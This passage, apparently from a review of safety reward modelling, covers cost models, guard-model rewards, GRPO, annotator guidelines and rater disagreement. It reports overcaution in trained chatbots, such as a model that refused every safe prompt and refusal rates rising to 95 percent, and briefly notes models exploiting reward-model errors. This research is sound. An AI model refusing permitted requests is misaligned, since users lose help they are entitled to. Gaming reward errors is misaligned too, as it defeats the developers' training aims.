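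The cost model's design can't account for all of the drop to 2.45 percent. Each round also brought new data and attack prompts, and 10 percent of the attack prompts went into the evaluation set. The language model was therefore tested on some prompts of the same kind as those it had just trained on.

Other experiments isolate the effect of the design better. The team trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights made the models less harmless, and the three highest made them less helpful. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, according to GPT-4. The best fixed weight might lie between two of the values they tried, so the experiment is better evidence that the adaptive method is convenient than that no fixed weight could match it.

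Dai and colleagues also tried using a safety classifier's logit as the cost, which improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model did. Ji and colleagues ran a related experiment on BeaverTails and used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

| Source of the training signal | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Harmlessness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
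| Helpfulness reward model and cost model | 85.57 | 82.57 |
| Helpfulness reward model and highest of 14 harm probabilities | 74.00 | 64.50 |
| Helpfulness reward model and mean of 14 harm probabilities | 69.43 | 59.07 |
| Comparisons of overall quality | 65.07 | 68.64 |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | 64.93 | 66.21 |

The cost model beat the better of the two classifier penalties by about 12 points on helpfulness and 18 on harmlessness. Both classifier penalties also did worse on harmlessness than the two methods that used only comparisons. This suggests that the ranking information mattered, though a penalty made from probabilities is also at a disadvantage because it hardly changes at the extremes. Dai and colleagues' result with logits, which don't have that problem, strengthens the case for comparisons.

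In 2024, Ji and colleagues at Peking University repeated the exercise for PKU-SafeRLHF, training three Alpaca-style models based on the first, second and third generations of Llama. They compared Safe RLHF, which uses separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, with ordinary RLHF, which here used a single overall judgement. Separate judgements raised the harmlessness win rate from 88.6 to 94.0 percent for the Llama 2 model and from 86.8 to 92.5 percent for the Llama 3 model, but by only 0.4 points for the Llama 1 model. Helpfulness improved by 3 to 6 points in all three.

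The choice of data made a larger difference. When the group trained the Llama 2 model on BeaverTails with separate judgements, its harmlessness win rate was 63.8 percent, about 25 points lower than with a single judgement on PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF, the newer dataset, includes the Llama 2 model's own responses, and a reward model may work better on the kind of text it was trained on.

### Do the comparisons drown out the labels?

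In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the cost model can give a harmless response a positive cost. A prompt with k responses yields k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so ten responses give 45 comparisons and 10 labels. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the loss pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one. With enough comparisons, Pandit and colleagues argue, this pressure overwhelms the harmless label.

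Their example has five responses. One is very safe, and its cost is held at −0.9. Another is also labelled safe, but annotators always judge it more harmful than the first. With a weight of 10 on the comparisons and 5 on the labels, the second response gets a cost of about +0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero.

This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison includes the labels of both responses. With five responses, each one takes part in four comparisons, so its label counts four times. However many responses there are, a response's label counts once for each comparison it is in. With equal weights, the second response in the example ends up at −0.45, which is still safe and is halfway between the very safe response and the imagined one at zero.

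The same reasoning works for any number of responses. If the highest-scoring safe response had a score above zero, a comparison with another safe response could push that score up with a strength of at most 0.5, because the formula already gives the observed judgement a probability of at least one half. The label that comes with that comparison would push the score down with a strength of more than 0.5, and comparisons with unsafe responses would also push it down. Lowering the score would therefore reduce the loss, so no safe response can stay above zero at the optimum. This assumes that each score can change independently. A real cost model uses the same parameters for all responses, so it can still make mistakes.

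The objection is stronger against the version of the loss in BeaverTails (Ji et al.), which has a separate average for the labels. If each answer counts once in that average, comparisons get twice the weight of labels, and the example does come out at about +0.1. But the ratio stays at two to one as k grows, and the second response becomes safe again once the very safe one has a cost below −1.1.

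In a second calculation, Pandit and colleagues get a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2 for a correctly scored pair because they enter the safe response where the formula expects the more harmful one. With the two responses swapped, the same scores give a loss of about 0.44.

The counting argument doesn't explain why a cost model would score harmless text too high, but the researchers present evidence that this happens. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The reply is that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model gave this reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It gave 0.70 to another reply, which refused to help someone get information from government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

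Pandit and colleagues also collected a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts and had people check the answers that each cost model marked as safe. The older Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 answers, and people confirmed that 86 of them were safe. Pandit and colleagues' cost model accepted 786, and people confirmed 714. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have rejected at least 628 safe answers.

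This high rejection rate is surprising because Safe RLHF trains the chatbot to lower the score that rejected its answers. Dai and colleagues' cost models also agreed with at least 84 percent of held-out safety labels in every round. The new prompts, which included jailbreaks, may have been very different from the original ones, or the two teams may have interpreted the scores differently. The training data may also be a cause, as the lock-picking example suggests. If alarming words appear mostly in responses that annotators labelled unsafe, a model of any of the three designs can learn to react to the words themselves.

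### Pandit and colleagues' remedy

Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned the last six layers of a Llama 2 chat model as a harm classifier, using 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs instead of comparisons. The data deliberately includes safe answers that contain alarming words, such as an explanation of ethical hacking in a class. Any information that could help someone do harm is labelled unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. The cost is the classifier's probability, between 0 and 1, that the response is harmful.

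They also replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is too high. The objective is

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − limit)

If the average cost is below the limit, making the model more cautious does not raise the objective. Above the limit, each increase in cost lowers the objective by λ times that increase. The researchers prove that at the optimum, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee requires λ to be at least 100. The proof assumes that the average reward is non-negative. If rewards can go as low as −R_max, λ has to be twice as large.

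This guarantee, which is the basis for the word "certifiable", is narrower than the word suggests. It limits the average cost rather than the cost of each response, holds only at the exact optimum, and relies on the classifier being right about what is harmful. The researchers chose λ by experiment, without using R_max. At λ = 30, all the answers they plotted fell on the safe side of the limit, but many lost much of their helpfulness score.

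In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model had a win rate against the Safe RLHF model of 59 percent for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The gap was much larger when the researchers used their own cost model to judge safety. On 120 jailbreak prompts, it classified 106 of the new model's answers as safe, but only 22 of the Safe RLHF model's. The human comparisons are a fairer measure because the cost model also provided the training signal for the new model.

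Pandit and colleagues changed the data, the loss and the penalty at once, so their experiment can't show which of these changes helped. They plan to separate the effects of the classifier and the penalty in future work. Their results don't contradict BeaverTails' finding that a cost model beats classifier penalties, because Ji and colleagues trained their classifiers on different data and combined 14 categories. Together, the two studies suggest that a label-only classifier can provide a useful reward if its training data contains enough harmless text that looks harmful.

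### Guard models and other label-based rewards

Label-based scores are now also used to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model. The company trained a safety reward model on 106,000 individual safe/unsafe labels and a separate helpfulness reward model on comparisons.

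R1's training rewarded answers to each general prompt for either safety or helpfulness, depending on which dataset the prompt came from. This avoids having to choose λ, but it means that a careful, informative answer to a safety prompt gets no more reward than a refusal if both look equally safe. The team used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead the model to exploit their errors.

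A guard model can provide the reward without any new labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment with two such rewards, a simple one for safety and a hybrid one that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals. With the simple reward, the guard model checked both the written reasoning and the final answer, and the model being trained earned a reward of 1 only if both were safe. A verdict of "controversial" counted as a failure.

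When the Qwen model reasoned before answering, the simple reward raised its refusal rate from 6.5 to 95.2 percent, much as it had without reasoning. The hybrid reward kept refusals at 6.2 percent, and a larger Qwen model judged 83.4 percent of the answers safe, up from 43.8 percent before training. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 13.7 to 16.6 percent, but the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2 percent.

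The hybrid reward never scores an unsafe answer above −10, however helpful it is, whereas the weighted sum R − λC lets an extremely helpful answer make up for being somewhat harmful. But if the guard model wrongly judges a good answer unsafe, the hybrid reward scores it among the worst.

The verdicts also depend on the mix of examples in the guard model's training data. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples led the guard model to reclassify some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. For a well-calibrated classifier, doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples halves the predicted odds that a text is unsafe, which lowers every logit by about 0.69. A text with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe would drop to 43 percent. Developers who use the verdict as a reward therefore partly set the boundary of acceptable behaviour by choosing how many safe examples to include.

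Yes/no rewards cause a further problem with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing about safety from that prompt.

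Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often this happens. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers includes both safe and unsafe ones is 99 percent when p is 0.5, 34 percent when p is 0.05, and 8 percent when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the prompts on which it behaves worst. When researchers trained Qwen and DeepSeek models on harmful prompts with a yes/no safety reward, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts, unsafe answers stayed common and became more varied. They attribute this to a part of the training objective that rewards variety, which still applies when the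 safety reward is the same for every answer in a group.

The Qwen Team avoided such groups by sampling eight answers to each prompt in advance and discarding prompts where all eight were safe or all were unsafe. This makes training more efficient, but it removes the prompts the model most needs to learn from. Chen, Zhang and colleagues keep these prompts and also train the model to imitate a safe reference answer. They use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and apply the KL penalty only to the harmless ones, so the model can move further from its old behaviour on harmful requests.

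The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench was 38.2 percent before training, 32.6 percent after ordinary GRPO and 3.2 percent after the new method. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary GRPO raised over-refusal on XSTest from 0.4 to 25.6 percent, while the new method left it at 0.4 percent. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the reference answers, which someone has to supply and which guide the model in far more detail than a yes/no verdict.

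Replacing the verdict with a graded score, such as a cost or a guard model's probability of "safe", makes exact ties unlikely, but GRPO still uses only differences within the group. If a group has two answers with safety probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into −1 and +1. Training then makes the second answer more likely, even though the guard model rates both as almost certainly harmful.

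## How do the instructions given to annotators shape the trained model?

A reward model learns to predict annotators' judgements, which depend on the instructions developers give them. A gap in those instructions can therefore lead to a recurring behaviour in the trained model. In several projects, researchers traced such a behaviour to the instruction that caused it.

### Picking the more harmful reply

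Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful because they mainly wanted to test training techniques, and they hoped that a large, varied dataset would make up for the lack of checking. They chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, without looking at their labels. When the researchers later compared their own judgements with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

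The instruction about which reply to pick had a clearer effect on the trained model. Picking the more harmful reply ranks the two replies just as well as picking the less harmful one. But the conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so the choice also determined what the next turn would contain. Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery and gets two replies, a refusal and a rough plan. The worker picks the plan, so the second turn begins after the assistant has already started helping. The data never shows how the assistant could have continued after refusing, for instance if the user had argued or explained why they needed the money.

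To favour the "hostage negotiator" the researchers wanted, a reward model needs comparisons in which workers preferred a patient explanation to a bare refusal. Asking workers "Which reply is more harmful?" was a poor way to get these comparisons, because the question gives them no reason to prefer the explanation when both replies are harmless. A longer reply may even seem riskier because it contains more to object to.

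During training, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the human comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside their range. More comparisons of the same kind would have helped little, because a flat refusal was already close to the least harmful reply possible. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They had told workers to pick the more harmful reply because this let them explore the model's weaknesses, which suited the team's other research. For anyone training a harmless chatbot, they recommended having workers pick the better reply.

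In early trials, workers who were told to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harmful behaviour sometimes got confused and made mistakes.

Later in 2022, for *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told the workers who judged finished models to prefer harmless replies that explained the problem over harmless replies that avoided the subject. Models trained only for helpfulness and models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness received much closer harmlessness scores than in the earlier work. The researchers suspected that the new instruction had lowered the scores of the models trained for both, because they were often evasive, and raised the scores of the helpfulness-only models.

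*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports a similar effect. One model became less helpful during training and then also did worse in harmlessness comparisons, because workers were told to mark down evasive replies when both replies were harmless. Harmlessness scores from studies with different instructions are therefore hard to compare, even if the same company ran them. These instructions were for evaluation, but a reward model trained on judgements made in the same way would presumably also favour explanations over evasion.

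### The model that refused everything

OpenAI gave its annotators far more guidance, but its model still refused too much. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who had worked with similar prompts and instructions for several months. The prompts fell into three groups: requests the model should refuse outright, requests about self-harm that it should refuse more gently, and safe requests that it should answer.

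For each prompt, an annotator sampled four responses from a model and rated them from 1 to 7. If the model should have refused, the annotator gave a perfect refusal a 7, a long-winded refusal a lower score, and a response with forbidden content a 1. The annotator also supplied an ideal response, and resampled if necessary to make the four scores as varied as possible.

The first model trained with this data got a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The researchers found that their instructions had asked for varied responses without specifying how many safe prompts should include a refusal for annotators to rate badly, and only a third did. The training set had 2,679 prompts to refuse outright and the same number of safe prompts, so high-rated refusals outnumbered low-rated ones by roughly 2,700 to 900.

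For the other two-thirds of the safe prompts, the reward model learned only that some answers were better than others, and none of those comparisons lowered the score of a refusal. On average, it scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers. A refusal was also the best response to a harmful request, so the same short apology scored well for almost any request, and the trained model could get a good score without distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones.

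The safety data made up about 1 percent of the reward model's training data. The rest was helpfulness data with no requests for unsafe content, so it probably contained few refusals. If so, nearly all of the reward model's training on refusals came from that 1 percent.

To repair the data, the researchers compiled a list of about 50 refusals. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses with a refusal from the list, so that the reward model's training data always ranked the refusal below a better answer. A second model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything.

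Human evaluators found no unsafe responses from the second model, but it was still overcautious. It refused about 15 percent of safe prompts, compared with 2 percent for a model trained only on helpfulness data. For example, it refused to give a user the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that a reward model can learn to recognise 50 stock refusals by their wording, and may then give other refusals a higher score.

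OpenAI's researchers audited a sample of labels every week to look for gaps in the instructions, and they had to explain with concrete examples what they meant by "diverse" responses. But because they checked labels one at a time, they could easily miss that the dataset as a whole contained too few bad refusals, since every rating could still be correct. They discovered the problem only after training a language model against the reward.

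In one of the company's experiments, some annotators who ranked responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues attribute this to incomplete instructions, which led annotators to fall back on personal biases. A reward model fitted to such rankings would push a chatbot to give the American number to everyone, and correcting this often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

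### Two questions instead of one

Even complete instructions can ask annotators to judge usefulness and danger at once. For the prompt about becoming a serial killer, one response refuses and the other gives a full answer. Two annotators might agree that the full answer is more useful and more dangerous. If they are asked only which response is better overall, they can still disagree because they weigh usefulness and danger differently.

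To test whether asking about helpfulness and safety separately would help, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall judgement for each pair of responses from the first round of Safe RLHF, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Annotators agreed 61.65 percent of the time on the overall judgement, compared with 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when the questions were separate. Two people choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time.

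The researchers checked a tenth of the annotators' work. They approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgements in that sample but less than 80 percent of the overall ones.

A model trained on the overall judgements became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This difference can't be attributed entirely to the wording of the question, because Safe RLHF also used a cost model and an adaptive penalty.

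In early discussions, the research team learned that crowdworkers could struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so it wrote two guides. One explained the categories of harm with examples, and the other explained how to rank the two qualities independently. The contractor also tested about 200 candidates against the researchers' answers and kept the 70 who passed. The agreement figures therefore come from a screened and trained group, and less prepared annotators might benefit less from separating the two judgments.

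In Safe RLHF, the researchers still have to weigh usefulness against danger when they set the limit on average cost, but that limit is easier to change than thousands of annotators' overall judgements.

### One rule at a time

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the question much further, into 23 short rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search the web. The rules in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) include "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Each participant received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had.

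A rule reward model was trained on these records to take a conversation and the text of a rule, and estimate the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. During training, Sparrow's reward combined its average score across the rules with a separate score for how much people liked its response. In the final tests, Sparrow also used the reward models to choose its answers, generating eight candidate responses and giving the one with the highest combined score. It broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of conversations in which people were trying to make it do so.

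The team compared specific rules with a single general one, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". They collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier chatbot. Participants tried to break a specific rule in about half of them and the general rule in the rest. Other people then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people for each rule and no more than five rules per person.

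Annotators agreed more on whether a conversation had broken any specific harm rule than on whether it had broken the general rule, though agreement on the specific rules was still far from perfect. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 for the specific rules (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46) on the same conversations. The intervals don't overlap.

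Specific instructions also changed what people looked for. Participants assigned the general rule could see the full list of specific harms, but they seemed less likely to think of trying to get financial advice than participants assigned the financial advice rule. But at least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at the general rule, or about 3 percent, revealed harms that the specific rules didn't cover, all involving misinformation or dangerous information.

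A classifier that was given the text of each rule was better than a general safety classifier at predicting whether a conversation broke any rule. Its AUC (the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen acceptable conversation) was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the general classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. Both classifiers were trained on the same rule-by-rule labels, so better labels can't explain the gap. However, the researchers built the two differently, which may account for some of it.

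Sparrow's training failed to reduce harms under the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect participants' well-being, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported a rule-breaking answer. They also suspected that two sets of instructions conflicted. Many of the people who picked the best response had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly picked responses that broke a rule. A clear, well-sourced answer to a medical question could score well for quality but poorly on the rule against medical advice.

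Some harms appear only across many conversations, so annotators who judge one conversation at a time can't detect them, however specific the rule. For example, Sparrow could obey its stereotype rule by never saying that women make bad scientists, yet still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, a measure of stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always following the stereotype. Much of the increase seemed to come from the model saying less often that it didn't know.

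### When the content policy changes

Each label reflects what the instructions meant when an annotator applied it. A company may later decide that its chatbot should discuss drug doses with users who want to reduce their risk, but the old labels will still mark those answers as unsafe.

When the instructions change, adding new labels to the old ones only shifts the average. Suppose a dataset has 300 labels for a type of answer from before the change, all "unsafe", and 100 from after it, all "safe". A harm classifier that fits the data well will give such an answer a 75 percent chance of being unsafe. If developers use that output as a penalty, the trained model will keep avoiding answers that the new instructions allow.

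In one experiment, Mu and colleagues fitted a reward model to outdated safety data, and the chatbot trained with it often refused requests it should have answered. They warn that labels can go out of date as models become more capable or users' behaviour changes, and that replacing them is slow and expensive.

Companies that moderate online content have the same problem and have tried several solutions. Their systems classify posts and advertisements, so the results may not carry over fully to reward models for chatbots. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), experts at the company relabel a reference set after each policy update. Comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of content the update affected, and the new labels become the standard for testing human and automated moderators. This process finds outdated labels in the reference set but doesn't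 correct those in the training data.

*ARGUS* (2026) describes a way to correct training data for advertising moderation. The researchers first train the model on examples of the new policy mixed with about 40 percent of the historical data, so that it learns the new categories without the old labels dominating. They then use the model to challenge labels that look outdated, in a procedure with the roles of prosecutor, defender and auditor.

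Another approach is to leave the policy out of the model's parameters. *Case as Judge* (2026) treats the correct label as dependent on the current policy, since an update can add labels or change which content falls under an existing one. The system looks up similar past cases in a library that moderators can edit, so a policy change requires no retraining. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model that takes both the policy and the content as input. Its training data labels the same content differently under contradictory policies, so the model can be accurate only if it follows the policy it is given.

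Sparrow's rule reward model also takes the text of each rule as input and is trained on separate labels for each rule. Developers can therefore drop a rule or change its weight without relabelling anything. If they change what a rule means, they need to check that the reward model applies the new wording correctly. In either case, they have to retrain the chatbot, because the old reward has already shaped its behaviour.

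### Do better guidelines remove the value judgement?

Some flaws in guidelines have little to do with values. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines from major language-processing venues, in which 77 percent had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales or missing edge cases. OpenAI's missing quota of bad refusals was one such practical flaw. Another is failing to specify whether annotators should judge the response alone or the whole exchange, which *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) discusses as a source of error. Correcting these flaws should improve the labels regardless of people's views on what is harmful.

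Clear rules still leave room for judgement. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, annotators saw each text with its risk category and the relevant rule. Their individual judgements matched the benchmark's labels for 88.1 percent of the simplest prompts but only 72.6 percent of responses. A language model wrote those labels, so some mismatches may be errors in the labels. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), two expert readers labelled answers to medical questions. They confirmed afterwards that they had understood the rule on contradictions in the same way, but they had applied it with different thresholds. In such cases, worked examples of borderline answers would probably help more than a longer definition.

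Where to draw that line is often a question of values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether someone may quote a slur to teach about it. Annotators will agree more often if the guideline explicitly allows or forbids this. But higher agreement isn't evidence that the guideline is right, because annotators would agree just as well if they all followed the opposite rule.

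In the sample rules for self-harm that Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published, the ideal response expresses sympathy and encourages the user to seek professional help, but doesn't provide specific resources. This avoids giving an American phone number to someone in another country, but it also leaves an American user without a number. A different team might have preferred to ask where the user lives, or to list hotlines for several countries, but annotators no longer make that decision once the rule is in the guidelines.

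Vague instructions let annotators decide what counts as harmful, but this can still leave the decision to a small group. Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers, and about 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of the data collected in the early part of the project. The reward model therefore learned what counts as harmful largely from a few US-based workers, who did not have to write down their criteria. Written rules are easier for outsiders to examine and dispute. Glaese and colleagues wrote theirs with advice from legal and other experts, and they wanted users and affected groups to have more say in future versions. They also warned that developers could use the same method to enforce harmful rules.

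In practice, the instructions can only be so detailed. Specific rules seem easier to apply, but Glaese and colleagues thought a person could keep only a handful in mind at once, so they gave each annotator no more than five. Covering 23 rules this way takes at least five people per conversation, and a policy with hundreds of rules would need far more.

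## What happens when annotators disagree?

Annotators often disagree even when they follow the same instructions. BeaverTails reports that workers agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68 percent of the time. Agreement was much lower when they compared answers, at 60.91 percent on which was less harmful and 62.39 percent on which was more helpful.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two people who each randomly labelled 55 percent of the pairs unsafe would agree on about 51 percent of the labels, and two people who flipped coins would agree on half of the comparisons. Agreement on the safety labels is therefore 63 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while agreement on the harmlessness comparisons is only 22 percent of the way. Annotators had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, so some disagreements about ranking may have come from disagreements about labels.

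Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 percent of the time on a sample that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on harm alone. Workers could record how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences from their data, so agreement was low even with the closest comparisons removed. They suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

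Both groups of annotators were small. About 20 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's early data, and the team hired others through Upwork, a freelancing site. BeaverTails used about 70 workers, all with some college education and good English. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. Agreement within such a group doesn't show that people outside it would agree.

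The rate of disagreement also depends on which answers people are judging. When Ji and colleagues compared verdicts from people, GPT-4 and their own classifier, the three disagreed far more about answers from the poorly trained Alpaca models than about those from safer chatbots.

### Mistakes, ambiguous rules and differing values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement. An annotator may make a mistake, such as misreading the task. The rules may be ambiguous, so that two careful people apply them differently. Or annotators may have different values and disagree about what is harmful even when the rules are clear. Developers can reduce mistakes with training and quality checks, and they can rewrite an ambiguous rule. When values differ, developers must decide whose view should count. The last two causes overlap, since making a vague rule precise can mean choosing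 between values.

A disagreement doesn't reveal its own cause, and asking annotators for their reasons is expensive and unreliable because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels that person gave. They call the result an annotator policy model, and build it in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in a dataset that matter for safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". For BeaverTails this left 483 concepts.
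2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. A text that mentions a weapon gets the weapon concept whether or not the mention is harmful.
3. The researchers fit a simple model to one annotator's labels, with the concepts as inputs. One version adds up weights that can't be negative. The other is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text has concepts A and B, or concept C". Both treat a text as safe unless its concepts provide evidence of harm.

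All the models use the same concepts, so the researchers can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them seems to follow.

The first test of the method used AI annotators. One copy of GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. Across five ordinary AI annotators and two datasets, the models predicted between 71 and 83 percent of new labels correctly. That is good for such simple models, but they still miss a substantial part of each annotator's behaviour.

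Each pair of the five AI annotators disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers in BeaverTails' drugs and weapons category. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that people probably disagree more often. The BeaverTails workers disagreed on about 18 percent of safety labels, within the same range, although that figure covers all 14 categories.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had people and language models label harmful social media posts about US elections, and found that the models agreed with each other more consistently than the people did. Replacing people with models may therefore reduce disagreement, but models trained on similar text can share errors.

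### Who finds a conversation unsafe?

Studying disagreement requires many more judgements of each text than a normal training set contains. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations. In each, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A "yes" to any question made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

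The team recruited raters across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. It then removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 raters answered "safe" about 60 percent of the time, "unsafe" 33 percent and "unsure" 6 percent.

Safety experts at the company also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the majority of raters in 34 percent of cases. The experts called 30 percent of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and 4 percent safe when the majority called them unsafe. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels may reflect knowledge of the company's policy as much as better judgement.

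In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 61 raters found this exchange unsafe and 35 found it safe. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. The White raters alone would not have produced a majority for "unsafe", so the label in a training set would have depended on which raters a company hired.

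Differences this large were not typical. Homan and colleagues analysed these ratings together with ratings of another 990 conversations by people in the United States and India. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own once the analysis accounted for other characteristics, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" verdicts according to a graph's caption.

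In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline, including a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm cases. Features of the prompts explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

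A person's demographic group is therefore a poor predictor of how they will judge a particular text, but individuals can still have consistent views of their own. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they gave it everyone's average ratings instead.

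### Finding the causes in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues fitted an annotator policy model to each DICES rater and compared it with one fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions. Some raters thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without objecting to a harmful remark. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions, which can encourage a user to say more about a harmful topic. The experts had called both kinds of reply safe.

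The researchers also fitted models to the majority view within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, in what looked like medical advice, and college-educated raters were more critical.

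These last results are the least reliable. With 350 conversations and many possible rules, a model can learn a rule from very few examples, and a group's majority may depend on a few people. The researchers also describe the dataset as having 123 raters and don't mention filtering, so some of the mistakes may come from the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed.

### Do experts agree?

When crowdworkers disagree, one option is to hire specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists, who rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

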